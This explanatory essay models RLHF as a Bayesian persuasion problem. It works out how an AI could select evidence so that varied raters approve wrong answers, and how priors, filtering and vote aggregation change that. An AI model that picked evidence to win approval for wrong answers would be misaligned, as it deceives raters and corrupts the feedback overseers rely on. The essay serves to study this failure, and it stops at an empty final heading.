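# Persuading a varied pool of raters: how different priors and vote aggregation affect the evidence an AI selects

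## Rater approval as a persuasion problem

Many conversational AI systems learn partly from human approval. People mark the answers they prefer, and training then shifts the system toward answers of that kind. This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition September 2026) now describes it as one of several training stages. A newer stage rewards the system only when a program can verify the result, as with much of mathematics and coding. Where no such program exists, a human rater has to judge the answer by the support it offers, such as a citation, a worked step or a quoted passage.

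When an AI selects evidence to win a rater's approval, it controls the information, but the rater makes the decision. The standard economic treatment of this kind of problem is Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), in which a prosecutor seeks convictions from a judge who reasons correctly about probabilities and knows what the prosecutor is doing. The model has a single judge with one set of beliefs, whereas an AI in training faces many raters who start from different beliefs. Developers then average the raters' verdicts or take a majority. This variety could make selected evidence less effective or give the AI more targets, depending on how a single rater responds to such evidence.

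### From a rating to a reward

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks RLHF into four steps. Human raters rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several people ranked the same output, the developers combine their rankings. They then use the results to train a reward model, which can score any output, including those no human has read. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. In *Llama 2* (2023), the reward model for the chat model learned patterns in the raters' preferences, which let the developers automate further preference decisions.

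Most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model fits scores to these picks using the Bradley–Terry rule. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The same rule converts votes into scores, so an answer preferred by two raters out of three ends up about 0.69 points ahead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this method needs no absolute measure of quality. But the scores also reflect whatever influenced the raters, and the same book warns that a rater may reward confidence in an answer that is wrong.

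The simpler label "approve" or "reject" is enough for what follows. It can be treated as a comparison with a fixed rival answer. Averaging many pairwise labels gives a Borda count, a topic that belongs with the case of one randomly assigned rater.

If answers with a certain kind of evidence win more approvals, the reward model scores such answers higher, and training makes that kind of evidence more common, in right and wrong answers alike if it helps both. The AI's answers then resemble those of someone who picks evidence to please the raters, even if the AI has no intention of influencing anyone. Lambert stresses a different hazard, over-optimisation, in which hard training exploits the mistakes of a reward model that is at best a proxy. The persuasion problem would remain even if the reward model matched the raters' judgments perfectly.

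### How many people judge an answer

The largest developers publish little about this. Lambert describes leading research as often hidden within large technology companies. Public datasets vary in how many people rate each item. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that no two people rated the same item in PRISM, because each conversation was assigned to one participant. MultiPref has four judgments for each of its 10,461 comparisons, two from crowdworkers and two from experts. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) used only one of those four, drawn at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". That suggests people who work with such data consider a single label per item typical.

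Others collect several labels per sample and discard those that disagree most. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025) gathered three to five independent judgments per sample from a pool of more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Raters marked their preference on a scale from −3 to 3. The team kept the three judgments closest to one another, dropped the sample if those were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. Agreement then reached 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team kept the three closest annotations and removed people who consistently disagreed with the rest. Some of that gain presumably reflects better work, and some comes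 from discarding labels that disagreed.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' manual and a weaker source, recommends using three raters per pair and discarding pairs with under 70% agreement. A two-to-one vote is 67% agreement, so only unanimous pairs are kept. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead stores the share of votes as a "soft" label, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side.

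Developers filter raters as well as items. According to Coyne, OpenAI soft-rejected candidates for its 2022 InstructGPT project who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time, while Anthropic's team chose not to filter by agreement that year, though it banned a few people whose work was very poor. Drawing on earlier accounts, *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) puts agreement at 76% for OpenAI's raters and 63% for Anthropic's. Jha found that even MultiPref's two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, the pairs still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

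### The AI as sender

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's terms, the AI is the sender and the rater is the receiver. The state of the world is whether the answer is correct or wrong. The rater's prior is the probability p that she gives the answer of being correct before she sees any evidence. This section assumes that p matches the base rate, the actual share of correct answers. The next section considers raters with different priors.

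The AI's choice is an evidence policy, a rule that fixes how often it shows each kind of evidence when the answer is correct and how often when the answer is wrong. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets out the order of events. The sender picks the policy, the receiver observes which policy it is, chance settles the state and then the message, and the receiver acts on the message. The rater's belief at that last point is her posterior. Bayes' rule gives it most simply in odds:

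posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A message's likelihood ratio is how often it appears when the answer is correct divided by how often it appears when the answer is wrong. The rater learns nothing about correctness from a message with a ratio of 1.

The rater approves an answer when her posterior probability that it is correct reaches a threshold t. If she loses a by approving a wrong answer and b by rejecting a correct one, her best threshold is t = a/(a + b), which is 1/2 when the two losses are equal. The AI receives a reward of 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, whether or not the answer is correct.

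The average of the rater's posteriors, weighted by how often she would see each message, must equal her prior, because the correct answers behind the various messages add up to all the correct answers. Evidence that sometimes raises her confidence must therefore lower it at other times. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved the converse, that any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior can arise from some evidence policy. Bayesian reasoning therefore puts no further restriction on the sender.

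### One rater, with a prior of one third

Suppose an AI gives a rater 300 answers, of which 100 are correct. Her prior that any given answer is correct is 1/3, and her threshold for approving it is 1/2. Without evidence she rejects everything, since each answer is more likely wrong than right. If the AI reveals the truth every time, she approves the 100 correct answers, an approval rate of 1/3.

The AI can raise its approval rate by showing convincing evidence for every correct answer and for a fraction q of the wrong ones. A rater who sees convincing evidence then faces 100 correct answers and 200q wrong ones, so her posterior probability that an answer is correct is 100/(100 + 200q). This is at least 1/2 when q is at most 1/2. At q = 1/2, the AI shows convincing evidence for 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and she approves all 200. The approval rate is 2/3, and half of the answers she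 approves are wrong.

No policy can do better against such a rater. Every approval needs a posterior of at least 1/2, and the average posterior is 1/3, so approvals cannot make up more than (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 of the cases. At that maximum, her posterior is 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, which averages to 1/3. In general, when the prior p is below the threshold t, the maximum approval rate is p/t.

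She rejects only answers she knows to be wrong. When she approves, she is indifferent between approving and rejecting, and she approves only because of the model's assumption that she settles ties in the AI's favour. An AI that didn't want to rely on this assumption could show convincing evidence for slightly under half the wrong answers and lose almost no approvals. The evidence benefits only the AI, because it doesn't improve her accuracy. If she had rejected everything without seeing evidence, she would have been right on 200 of the 300 answers. With the evidence, she approves 100 correct answers and rejects 100 wrong ones, so she is still right on 200.

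The AI must give a stricter rater better evidence. With a threshold of 3/4, the likelihood ratio has to be at least 6, up from 2. The AI can then back only one wrong answer in six, and its approval rate falls to 4/9. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example follows the same pattern. Their judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The investigation that is best for the prosecutor leads to convictions in 60% of cases.

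### The picture behind the calculation

A graph shows the same result and is useful when there are several thresholds. The horizontal axis is the rater's belief that the answer is correct, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the AI's chance of approval at that belief. The graph is a single step, at 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and at 1 for beliefs of 1/2 or more.

The concave closure of the graph is the lowest concave curve that never dips below it, like a string stretched tightly over the top. Here it rises in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the edge of the step, then runs flat along the top. Its height at the rater's prior is the best approval rate any evidence policy can reach. This is because evidence splits the prior into two posteriors, one on either side of it, and the AI's average approval is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the graph at those two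 posteriors. The concave closure gives the greatest height any such line can reach. At a prior of 1/3, that height is 2/3.

| Rater's prior | Approval without evidence | Best approval rate with chosen evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom rows, the rater already leans toward approval, so the AI gains nothing by providing evidence. Evidence good enough to expose some of the wrong answers would reduce the AI's approvals.

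Selecting evidence can raise average approval because a rater's decision jumps from reject to approve at a threshold posterior. If she instead reported her posterior as a score between 0 and 1, the score would be linear in the posterior, and its average would equal the prior, 1/3, under every evidence policy. HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to 3 falls between these cases, with several smaller jumps. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the gain from persuasion may become arbitrarily small as the number of available actions grows. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether a developer keeps the grades or converts them to winners and losers.

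### What the calculation takes for granted

The example assumes that the rater knows the evidence policy. This seems a strong assumption, and Kamenica defends it case by case. The model still applies if a school knows each student's ability before it hands out grades, as long as employers know how the school turns ability into grades. An AI does have a consistent policy, because it applies the same one to thousands of answers while its weights stay fixed, but raters would have difficulty learning it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that people labelled about 225 examples each for MultiPref and about 75 each for HelpSteer2. The answers in HelpSteer3 came from 17 different models, so its raters saw a mixture of policies. To learn one policy from experience, a rater would also need to be told afterwards which of the answers she approved were wrong.

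If a rater ignores how the AI selects evidence and assumes that only correct answers come with supporting evidence, the AI can get every wrong answer approved by supplying such evidence for it. Approval then rises from two thirds to 100%, while the share of correct answers stays at one third.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their sender does at least as well as a sender in any other communication game, including a sender who cannot commit to a policy. Weaker senders therefore cannot exceed 2/3 when the rater understands the game, but an AI could exceed it when the rater doesn't.

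Some evidence suggests that simple learners find the policy on their own. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, simulated a professor recommending students to a recruiter, where one in three students was strong. Each party was a bandit algorithm, which tries options and increasingly favors those that have produced higher rewards. A trial lasted 200,000 interactions, and the professor's algorithm could switch policy every 50. It settled mainly on two policies. One recommended every strong student and 45% of the weak ones, close to the theoretical 50%. The other recommended no strong students and 55% of the weak ones, which is the same policy with the meanings of the two messages swapped. The professor's average reward was 0.54, against a theoretical 0.67. The shortfall is unsurprising, since a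 recruiter that is still learning will sometimes reject students it would hire in theory. Unlike raters, however, the recruiter saw the professor's policy before every decision.

The model also assumes that the rater updates by Bayes' rule and sees only what the AI shows her. The second assumption doesn't always hold in practice. HelpSteer3's instructions banned raters from using language models but encouraged them to check claims by internet search, and every independent check reduces the AI's control over the evidence.

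Last, she labels sincerely, approving exactly when her own posterior favors approval. But the filters described above keep raters in the pool for agreeing with the researchers or with their colleagues, which gives her a reason to guess what those people will say.

### What the labels are for

Whether a dissenting label is a mistake depends on what the developers wanted from the raters, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. The first is extension, in which raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. InstructGPT's researchers acknowledged this when they described the system as aligned to their own preferences. The second is evidence, in which labels help establish either a fact (is this dosage right?) or what a community thinks (would people find this offensive?). The third is authority, in which a representative group of raters has standing to decide,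 much like a small legislature, and its verdict counts because of who they are.

Disagreement among raters means something different in each case. Under extension, it is noise around the designers' view. When labels are evidence about a fact, two raters who contradict each other cannot both be right, so it makes sense to measure agreement or take a majority. When labels are supposed to sample a community's wishes, the developers want to measure the spread of opinion, and Coyne argues for recording the percentage and against validating raters by how well they agree. Coyne also argues against validating raters this way under authority, though majority rule may be a fair way to settle the matter there. Coyne objects that real projects mix these purposes, for example by recruiting people for their variety and then averaging out their differences.

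The persuasion model described here concerns evidence about a fact, because its answers are correct or wrong regardless of what anyone wants. Even for questions of fact, agreement between raters is a poor guide to accuracy. If two raters with a prior of 1/3 both see the evidence in the worked example, they agree on all 300 answers, but 100 of the 200 answers they both approve are wrong.

A more sceptical rater might start with a probability of 1/5 that an answer is right. Convincing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises that only to 1/3, so she rejects every answer the others approve. If three raters approve an answer and she alone rejects it, a rule that keeps the three closest judgments drops hers, and the record shows unanimous approval. She saw the same evidence as the others, so her judgment was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but her rejection was the only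 sign in the data that the evidence was weak.

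## What it means for raters to hold different priors

Suppose two people rate the same AI answer about the dose of a drug. Before seeing the AI's evidence, one thinks the answer has a 50% chance of being correct and the other thinks it has a 20% chance. Both want accurate answers and approve an answer when they think it is more likely right than wrong. They differ only in their priors, and economists call this having heterogeneous priors. At most one of these priors can match the base rate, but the single-rater model assumed that the rater's prior always did.

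In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) worked out how different priors affect a sender who faces one receiver. They study open disagreement, in which each person knows that the other starts from a different probability and neither changes their own because of it. They also assume that nobody initially rules out any state, because a rater with a prior of exactly 0 would stay at 0 whatever she saw.

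People can openly disagree even if they all reason well, because Bayes' rule determines how a person should change her beliefs but puts few limits on where she should begin. Alonso and Câmara suggest that people may start with different beliefs when no experiment or historical record settles the question. A rater who never learns which of her approved answers were wrong has no such record.

### Other reasons why raters disagree

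A rater's approval threshold, or standard of proof, is how sure she must be that an answer is correct before she approves it. Someone who rates medical answers might want to be 90% sure, because an approved error could hurt a patient, while someone who rates film trivia might settle for 50%. These two raters could be equally sure of an answer and still vote differently.

Raters can also differ in their values, meaning what they think makes an answer good. If one rater rejects an accurate answer because it is rude and another approves it, confirming its accuracy won't resolve their disagreement. By contrast, raters who differ only in their priors or their standards of proof would vote alike once they knew which answers were correct.

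Private knowledge is easy to mistake for a prior. A pharmacist may doubt a dosage answer before she sees the AI's citation, but she will tend to doubt wrong answers more than correct ones, whereas a rater with a prior of 1/5 doubts them all equally. If the other raters learned of the pharmacist's doubt, they would also revise their own beliefs, because it carries information they lack. For this reason Alonso and Câmara, following the game theorist Robert Aumann, hold that rational people who openly disagree must have different priors.

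Finally, some raters give different verdicts on the same answer on different days, so no single prior or standard of proof describes them.

### Agreeing about the evidence

People who disagree about whether an answer is correct can still agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the answer were right or wrong. Two doctors may differ on how likely a patient is to have an infection, yet both accept that a test detects 90% of infections and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Alonso and Câmara call such evidence "commonly understood", meaning that everyone would agree on how likely each message (here, a test result) was if they knew the true state (whether the patient is infected).

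Suppose an AI attaches a convincing citation to every correct answer and to half the wrong ones, and the raters know this. A rater with a prior of 1/2 expects to see the citation on 75% of answers, and a rater with a prior of 1/5 expects it on 60%. Their expectations differ only because they disagree about how many answers are correct.

The assumption of common understanding is less likely to hold in rating work than for a medical test with published error rates. Raters mostly have to guess the AI's evidence policy, and they may guess differently. If a rater believes the AI cites sources as readily for wrong answers as for right ones, a citation won't change her belief. From a single vote, she would look the same as someone with a very low prior. Alonso and Câmara note that when people disagree about the evidence itself, one person's posteriors may no longer be enough to work out another's.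 The rest of the analysis assumes common understanding.

### The likelihood ratio each rater needs

A rater with threshold t approves when her posterior odds reach t/(1 − t). Dividing this by her prior odds gives the likelihood ratio she needs:

required likelihood ratio = [t/(1 − t)] × [(1 − p)/p]

With a threshold of 1/2, the first factor is 1, leaving (1 − p)/p, the odds against the answer before she sees any evidence. To convince her, the evidence has to outweigh these odds.

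The standard example of a pool has three raters. Each has a threshold of 1/2, and the base rate is 1/3, so 100 of every 300 answers are correct.

| Rater | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed | Posterior of someone who knows the base rate | Wrong answers that can carry the evidence, if all correct ones do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | all |
| Middle | 1/3 | 2 | 1/2 | half |
| Sceptical | 1/5 | 4 | 2/3 | a quarter |

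The fourth column puts the three raters on one scale. Someone who knows the base rate starts with odds of 1 to 2. Likelihood ratios of 1, 2 and 4 turn these into odds of 1 to 2, 1 to 1 and 2 to 1, which are probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. These are also the actual shares of answers that are correct at each strength of evidence. The lenient rater approves as long as the evidence doesn't count against the answer, so she will approve answers with a likelihood ratio of 1, two-thirds of which are wrong.

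Only the middle rater's prior is accurate, but the sceptical rater judges the most answers correctly when each rater works alone with an AI that has fitted its evidence to her. The lenient rater approves everything and is right on 100 of the 300 answers. The middle rater is right on 200, as in the single-rater example. To convince the sceptical rater, the AI has to limit its convincing evidence to the 100 correct answers and 50 of the wrong ones, so she is right on 250.

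*Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025) describes a similar effect. In one example, a consultant who cares only about sustainability advises a company that cares only about profit on whether to continue a project. The company knows that a project has a 35% chance of being sustainable and a 30% chance of being profitable, but it wrongly treats the two as independent, so it puts the chance of both at 10.5% when the true figure is 15%. To persuade this company, the consultant has to make the advice more informative about profit. The company then makes the right choice 75.8% of the time, compared with 70% if its prior had been correct, and the consultant's success rate falls from 95% to 89.2%. Senkov and Kerman show that the same mistake can hurt the receiver under other priors. It helps only when it makes the receiver underestimate the probability of the states in which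 the two parties want the same thing.

### A different prior as a different set of stakes

The sceptical rater votes exactly like a rater who knows that the base rate is 1/3 but demands a posterior of 2/3. The match holds for every possible message. With a and b again standing for the losses from approving a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one, a rater approves after a message m if

p × Pr(m | correct) × b ≥ (1 − p) × Pr(m | wrong) × a

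A rater's prior affects her votes only by multiplying her losses, so we can replace it with the base rate and rescale the two losses to compensate without changing any of her votes. For the sceptical rater, b is multiplied by (1/5)/(1/3) = 0.6 and a by (4/5)/(2/3) = 1.2. The lenient rater's losses become 1.5b and 0.75a. If a and b were equal before rescaling, the sceptical rater's threshold becomes 1.2/(1.2 + 0.6) = 2/3 and the lenient rater's becomes 1/3.

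Alonso and Câmara apply the same step to the sender. A sender with her own prior behaves like one who shares the receiver's prior but whose payoff in each state is multiplied by the ratio of the two priors. In *Rationalizable Persuasion*, Shimoji (2016) allows several receivers with different priors. He points out that the sender's problem can be solved as if everyone shared a prior, because each person's prior multiplies the message probabilities in that person's payoff. Results about raters with different thresholds and a common prior therefore also apply to raters with different priors.

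The rescaled losses are still positive, so all three raters want correct answers approved and wrong ones rejected. If they knew the truth, they would vote unanimously, but that agreement alone doesn't protect them from selected evidence when a majority decides.

Alonso and Câmara warn that the rescaled payoffs are often hard to interpret or defend on economic grounds. In a rating project, the right remedy also depends on which description is true. A developer could tell the sceptical rater the true base rate, and if she believed it, she would become a middle rater. A rater who demands a posterior of 2/3 because she thinks approved errors are harmful would already know the base rate, so telling her would not change her threshold.

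### From one rater's posterior to another's

If raters agree on how the evidence behaves, one rater's posterior determines every other rater's. Let p(θ) and p′(θ) be the priors of two raters for state θ, and let r(θ) = p′(θ)/p(θ). If the first rater's posterior after some message is q(θ), Alonso and Câmara show that the second rater's is

q′(θ) = q(θ) r(θ) / Σ q(s) r(s)

where the sum runs over all states s. The formula doesn't contain the message or the evidence policy. Both raters multiply their priors by the same message probabilities, so those probabilities cancel and only the old disagreement remains.

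The message that brings the middle rater to 1/2 leaves the sceptical and lenient raters with different posteriors. The ratio of the sceptical rater's prior to the middle rater's is (1/5)/(1/3) = 0.6 for "correct" and (4/5)/(2/3) = 1.2 for "wrong", so her posterior is (0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.2) = 1/3. The same calculation puts the lenient rater at 2/3.

This limits what an AI can do with a public signal. Laclau and Renou (2016) write in *Public persuasion* that a sender who steers one receiver's beliefs loses control over the beliefs of the others. A politician cannot use one speech to convince some voters that he is further to the right than they had thought and others that he is further to the left. In the standard pool, any public signal strong enough to persuade the sceptical rater also persuades the middle and lenient raters. Alonso and Câmara conclude that disagreement doesn't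 give the sender "more ways" to persuade. It can still make the existing ways more valuable to the sender, because the sender and receiver disagree about how often each message will appear.

### What one rater expects another to conclude

A rater expects her posterior to equal her prior on average. Someone with a different prior will expect a different average for her posterior. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, proved a result about this for two states, which they call "information validates the prior". Suppose Anne and Bob have different priors but agree on how likely each piece of evidence is in each state. Anne then expects more informative evidence to bring Bob's posterior, on average, closer to her own prior, and Bob expects the same evidence to bring Anne's posterior closer to his. One source of evidence is more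 informative than another, in this sense, if adding noise to the first could produce the second.

The middle rater's expectations about her colleagues' beliefs illustrate the theorem. Without evidence, the sceptical rater stays at 0.20 and the lenient rater at 0.50. If the evidence always reveals the truth, the middle rater expects each colleague's belief to average 0.33, her own prior. Under the policy that backs every correct answer and half the wrong ones, she expects convincing evidence two thirds of the time. That evidence would move the sceptical rater to 1/3 and the lenient rater to 2/3, and without it, both would drop to 0. She therefore expects their beliefs to average 0.22 and 0.44, each partway from the colleague's prior to 0.33.

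The proof uses the formula that converts Anne's posterior into Bob's. If Anne's prior is lower than Bob's, the formula's curve is concave, meaning that it bends downward. More informative evidence spreads out her possible posteriors, which lowers the average height of a concave curve. If Anne's prior is higher, the curve bends upward and the average rises.

Two raters with different priors both expect evidence to shrink the gap between their beliefs on average, although a particular message can widen it. The gap between the middle and sceptical raters starts at 0.13. The convincing message widens it to 0.17, because it moves the middle rater to 1/2 and the sceptical rater to 1/3. The other message reduces it to 0.

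For an AI in training, the theorem matters most when raters give grades. The AI's average reward depends on how often answers are actually correct, so the base rate replaces the sender's prior. If raters report their posteriors as scores, any informative evidence raises the sceptical rater's average score, and full disclosure raises it most, from 0.20 to 0.33. Any informative evidence lowers the lenient rater's average score, so the AI does best by showing her nothing informative. The theorem is about average beliefs, so it doesn't determine how often a rater who only approves or rejects will approve.

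### Why a third state gives the sender more to work with

With only two states, a sender who wants to raise the receiver's average belief can't gain by providing evidence if the receiver is more optimistic than the sender. Alonso and Câmara show that the sender can sometimes gain when there are three states. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a new policy. The policy's benefit to the bureaucrat's agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and so expects a benefit of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, and so expects 1.7. If a pilot study revealed the exact benefit, the politician would expect effort to fall to 1.1.

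The politician does better with a pilot study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, the bureaucrat's effort drops to 1.5. If it isn't, the benefit must be 1 or 2, and he considers 2 five times as likely, so his effort rises to 1.83. The politician thinks there is a 0.90 chance that the benefit isn't 1.5, so she expects average effort of 0.90 × 1.83 + 0.10 × 1.5 = 1.8. The bureaucrat thinks that chance is only 0.60, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, as before.

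Now suppose an answer can be poor, passable or excellent. The AI's answers actually occur in the politician's proportions, but the rater has the bureaucrat's prior and grades each answer by its expected quality. The AI reports only whether an answer is passable. The rater thinks excellent answers are common, so she takes "not merely passable" as praise, when it nearly always means that the answer is poor. The reports raise her average grade from 1.7 to 1.8, while the true average is 1.1.

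Kartik and colleagues extend their theorem to many states only under two conditions, which rule out this trick. First, the better the state, the more probability one person's prior must give it relative to the other's. Second, the evidence must be monotone, meaning that better messages consistently point to better states. The politician and bureaucrat meet the first condition, but the pilot study violates the second because one message covers both the best state and the worst.

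The example is typical. Alonso and Câmara prove that with three or more states the sender gains from some evidence policy for almost every pair of priors. The reason is easier to see on a graph that plots each state's value on the horizontal axis and the ratio of the sender's prior to the receiver's on the vertical axis. A sender who simply wants a higher action can gain unless all the points lie on one straight line that is flat or slopes downward. The line is flat when the sender and receiver have the same prior. With two states there are only two points, which always lie on a line, and the line slopes downward whenever the receiver is more optimistic than the sender. Three points line up only by coincidence, and almost any small change in either prior moves them out of line. In the politician's case the ratios are 8.5, 0.25 and 0.1, which drop steeply and then level off, so the points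 don't lie on a line.

Alonso and Câmara's *Online Appendix* also gives a way to find the best policy, by scoring each pair of states on how much the sender gains when the receiver can't tell them apart. The score is the difference between the two prior ratios multiplied by the difference between the two values, and is positive when the receiver is more optimistic than the sender about that pair. Here it is 8.4 for states 1 and 2, about 4.1 for 1 and 1.5, and under 0.1 for 1.5 and 2, so the politician does best to leave 1 and 2 mixed and separate 1.5 from both.

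The general result requires that the receiver's action depend only on an expected value and that the sender's payoff change smoothly with that action. A rater who gives fine-grained grades roughly meets these conditions, but one who votes yes or no doesn't. The theorem also assumes that the sender can use any evidence without penalty, so the gain it gives is an upper bound and may be small. In the example, the gain is 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 2. The appendix shows that the sender doesn't have to know the receiver's exact prior if the possible priors are close enough together.

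### How far real raters differ

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement among annotators in five datasets of subjective judgments. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judgment | Items | Raters | Raters per item | Alpha |
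|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 350 | 123 | 123 | 0.24 |
| Offensiveness | 1,500 | 262 | 8.7 | 0.29 |
| Patient-centred communication | 2,230 | 589 | 3.3 | 0.29 |
| Politeness | 3,718 | 506 | 6.7 | 0.44 |
| Toxicity | 107,620 | 17,172 | 4.7 | 0.27 |

An alpha of 0.24 means the raters disagreed about three quarters as much as they would have by chance. The safety data are the most informative about a pool because all 123 people rated every item. Age strongly predicted ratings of toxicity and patient communication, but Xu and colleagues found that demographic traits predicted little about the safety ratings.

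These figures show that people in the same pool often reach different verdicts, but they don't measure priors. Whether a comment is offensive depends partly on values, and two people may also have different thresholds for calling it offensive. To measure priors, a developer would have to ask raters, before showing them the evidence, how likely an answer is to be correct.

Some of the disagreement comes from individual raters being inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested for this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They used text embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

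Similar prompts may deserve different scores, so stronger evidence of inconsistency comes from prompts that are identical or mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where one person rated an identical prompt and response inconsistently, and judged that in 25 of them the annotator had no real preference. One annotator scored the same simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, they compared three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person scored two versions of a request to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Three pairs are a small sample for estimating a general rate, but differences this large are hard to attribute to a stable prior.

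Inconsistency affects a majority more when it tends to push ratings in one direction, as it did in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Part of this gap may arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

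Besides removing noise, that filter left a stricter set of raters than the standard pool, and their majority needed more convincing before it would pass a prompt as harmless. Developers couldn't easily have screened for inconsistency when recruiting, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of it. We also can't tell from the flipped labels which majority was right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

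## One randomly assigned rater and average approval

In many rating projects only one person judges each answer, and the AI doesn't know in advance who she will be. Suppose a developer draws her at random from the standard pool of a lenient, a middle and a sceptical rater. If a message would persuade two of the three, the answer has a 2/3 chance of approval. If all three rated the answer instead, and the developer averaged their verdicts with 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, the result would also be 2/3. For a pool of n raters, let αᵢ(m) be 1 if rater i approves after message m and 0 if she rejects. Then

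chance that a random rater approves after m = [α₁(m) + … + αₙ(m)]/n = mean approval after m

The two are still equal when averaged over all the messages an evidence policy sends, so the same policy is best for the AI in both projects. A single label is noisier than an average, but the noise largely cancels over thousands of answers.

The equality holds only if the choice of rater is independent of the answer and its evidence. It fails if a developer sends medical questions to doctors, or if raters skip answers they find hard to judge.

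Persuading a rater drawn at random from a varied pool is equivalent to persuading a single rater of unknown type, where the probability of each type is its share of the pool. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021) applies this equivalence to a politician and a group of voters who share a prior but differ in how convinced they must be before they approve. It replaces the voters with one receiver who has a private cutoff. Rescaling each rater's stakes also turns the standard pool's three priors into cutoffs of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3.

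### The best message for all three

*Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2021) describes a message to a receiver of unknown type as a list of the types the sender tells to approve. Evidence that persuades a stricter rater also persuades the more lenient ones, so the AI only has to choose the strictest rater it will try to convince. The table gives the outcome for 300 answers, 100 of them correct, when the AI backs every correct answer and as many wrong ones as that rater will tolerate. The figures for this pool and its variations are original calculations, not published results.

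| Hardest rater convinced | Answers that can carry the evidence | Share of raters who approve them | Mean approval | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 300 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Middle | 200 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Sceptical | 150 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The AI does best with evidence that persuades even the sceptical rater. All three raters then approve the same 150 answers and reject the rest.

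No mixture of the three policies does better. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) recounts that the concave closure used for a single rater also gives the best public signal for a pool. For this pool, mean approval rises by 1/3 at each of the posteriors 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Its concave closure rises in a straight line from zero approval at a posterior of 0 to full approval at a posterior of 2/3, so at the base rate of 1/3 the best achievable mean approval is 1/2.

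If all three raters in the pool were middle raters, the AI would get a mean approval of 2/3, and the raters would approve half the wrong answers. Replacing two of them with a lenient and a sceptical rater halves that share. Most of the benefit goes to the lenient rater. She would approve all 200 wrong answers if the AI knew her type, but she approves only 50 as one of three possible raters, because she gets evidence meant for the sceptical rater.

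This protection disappears if the AI can see each rater's type before it chooses evidence, because it can then fit the evidence to that rater. The lenient, middle and sceptical raters' approval rates would be 1, 2/3 and 1/2, an average of 13/18, or about 72%. They would approve all, half and a quarter of the wrong answers, an average of 7/12, or about 58%. Both averages are higher than in the pool of identical middle raters. The maximum approval rate, p/t, falls more and more slowly as a rater's standard rises, so the lenient rater's rate is further above the middle rater's (by 1/3) than the sceptical rater's is below it (by 1/6).

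### How many sceptics it takes

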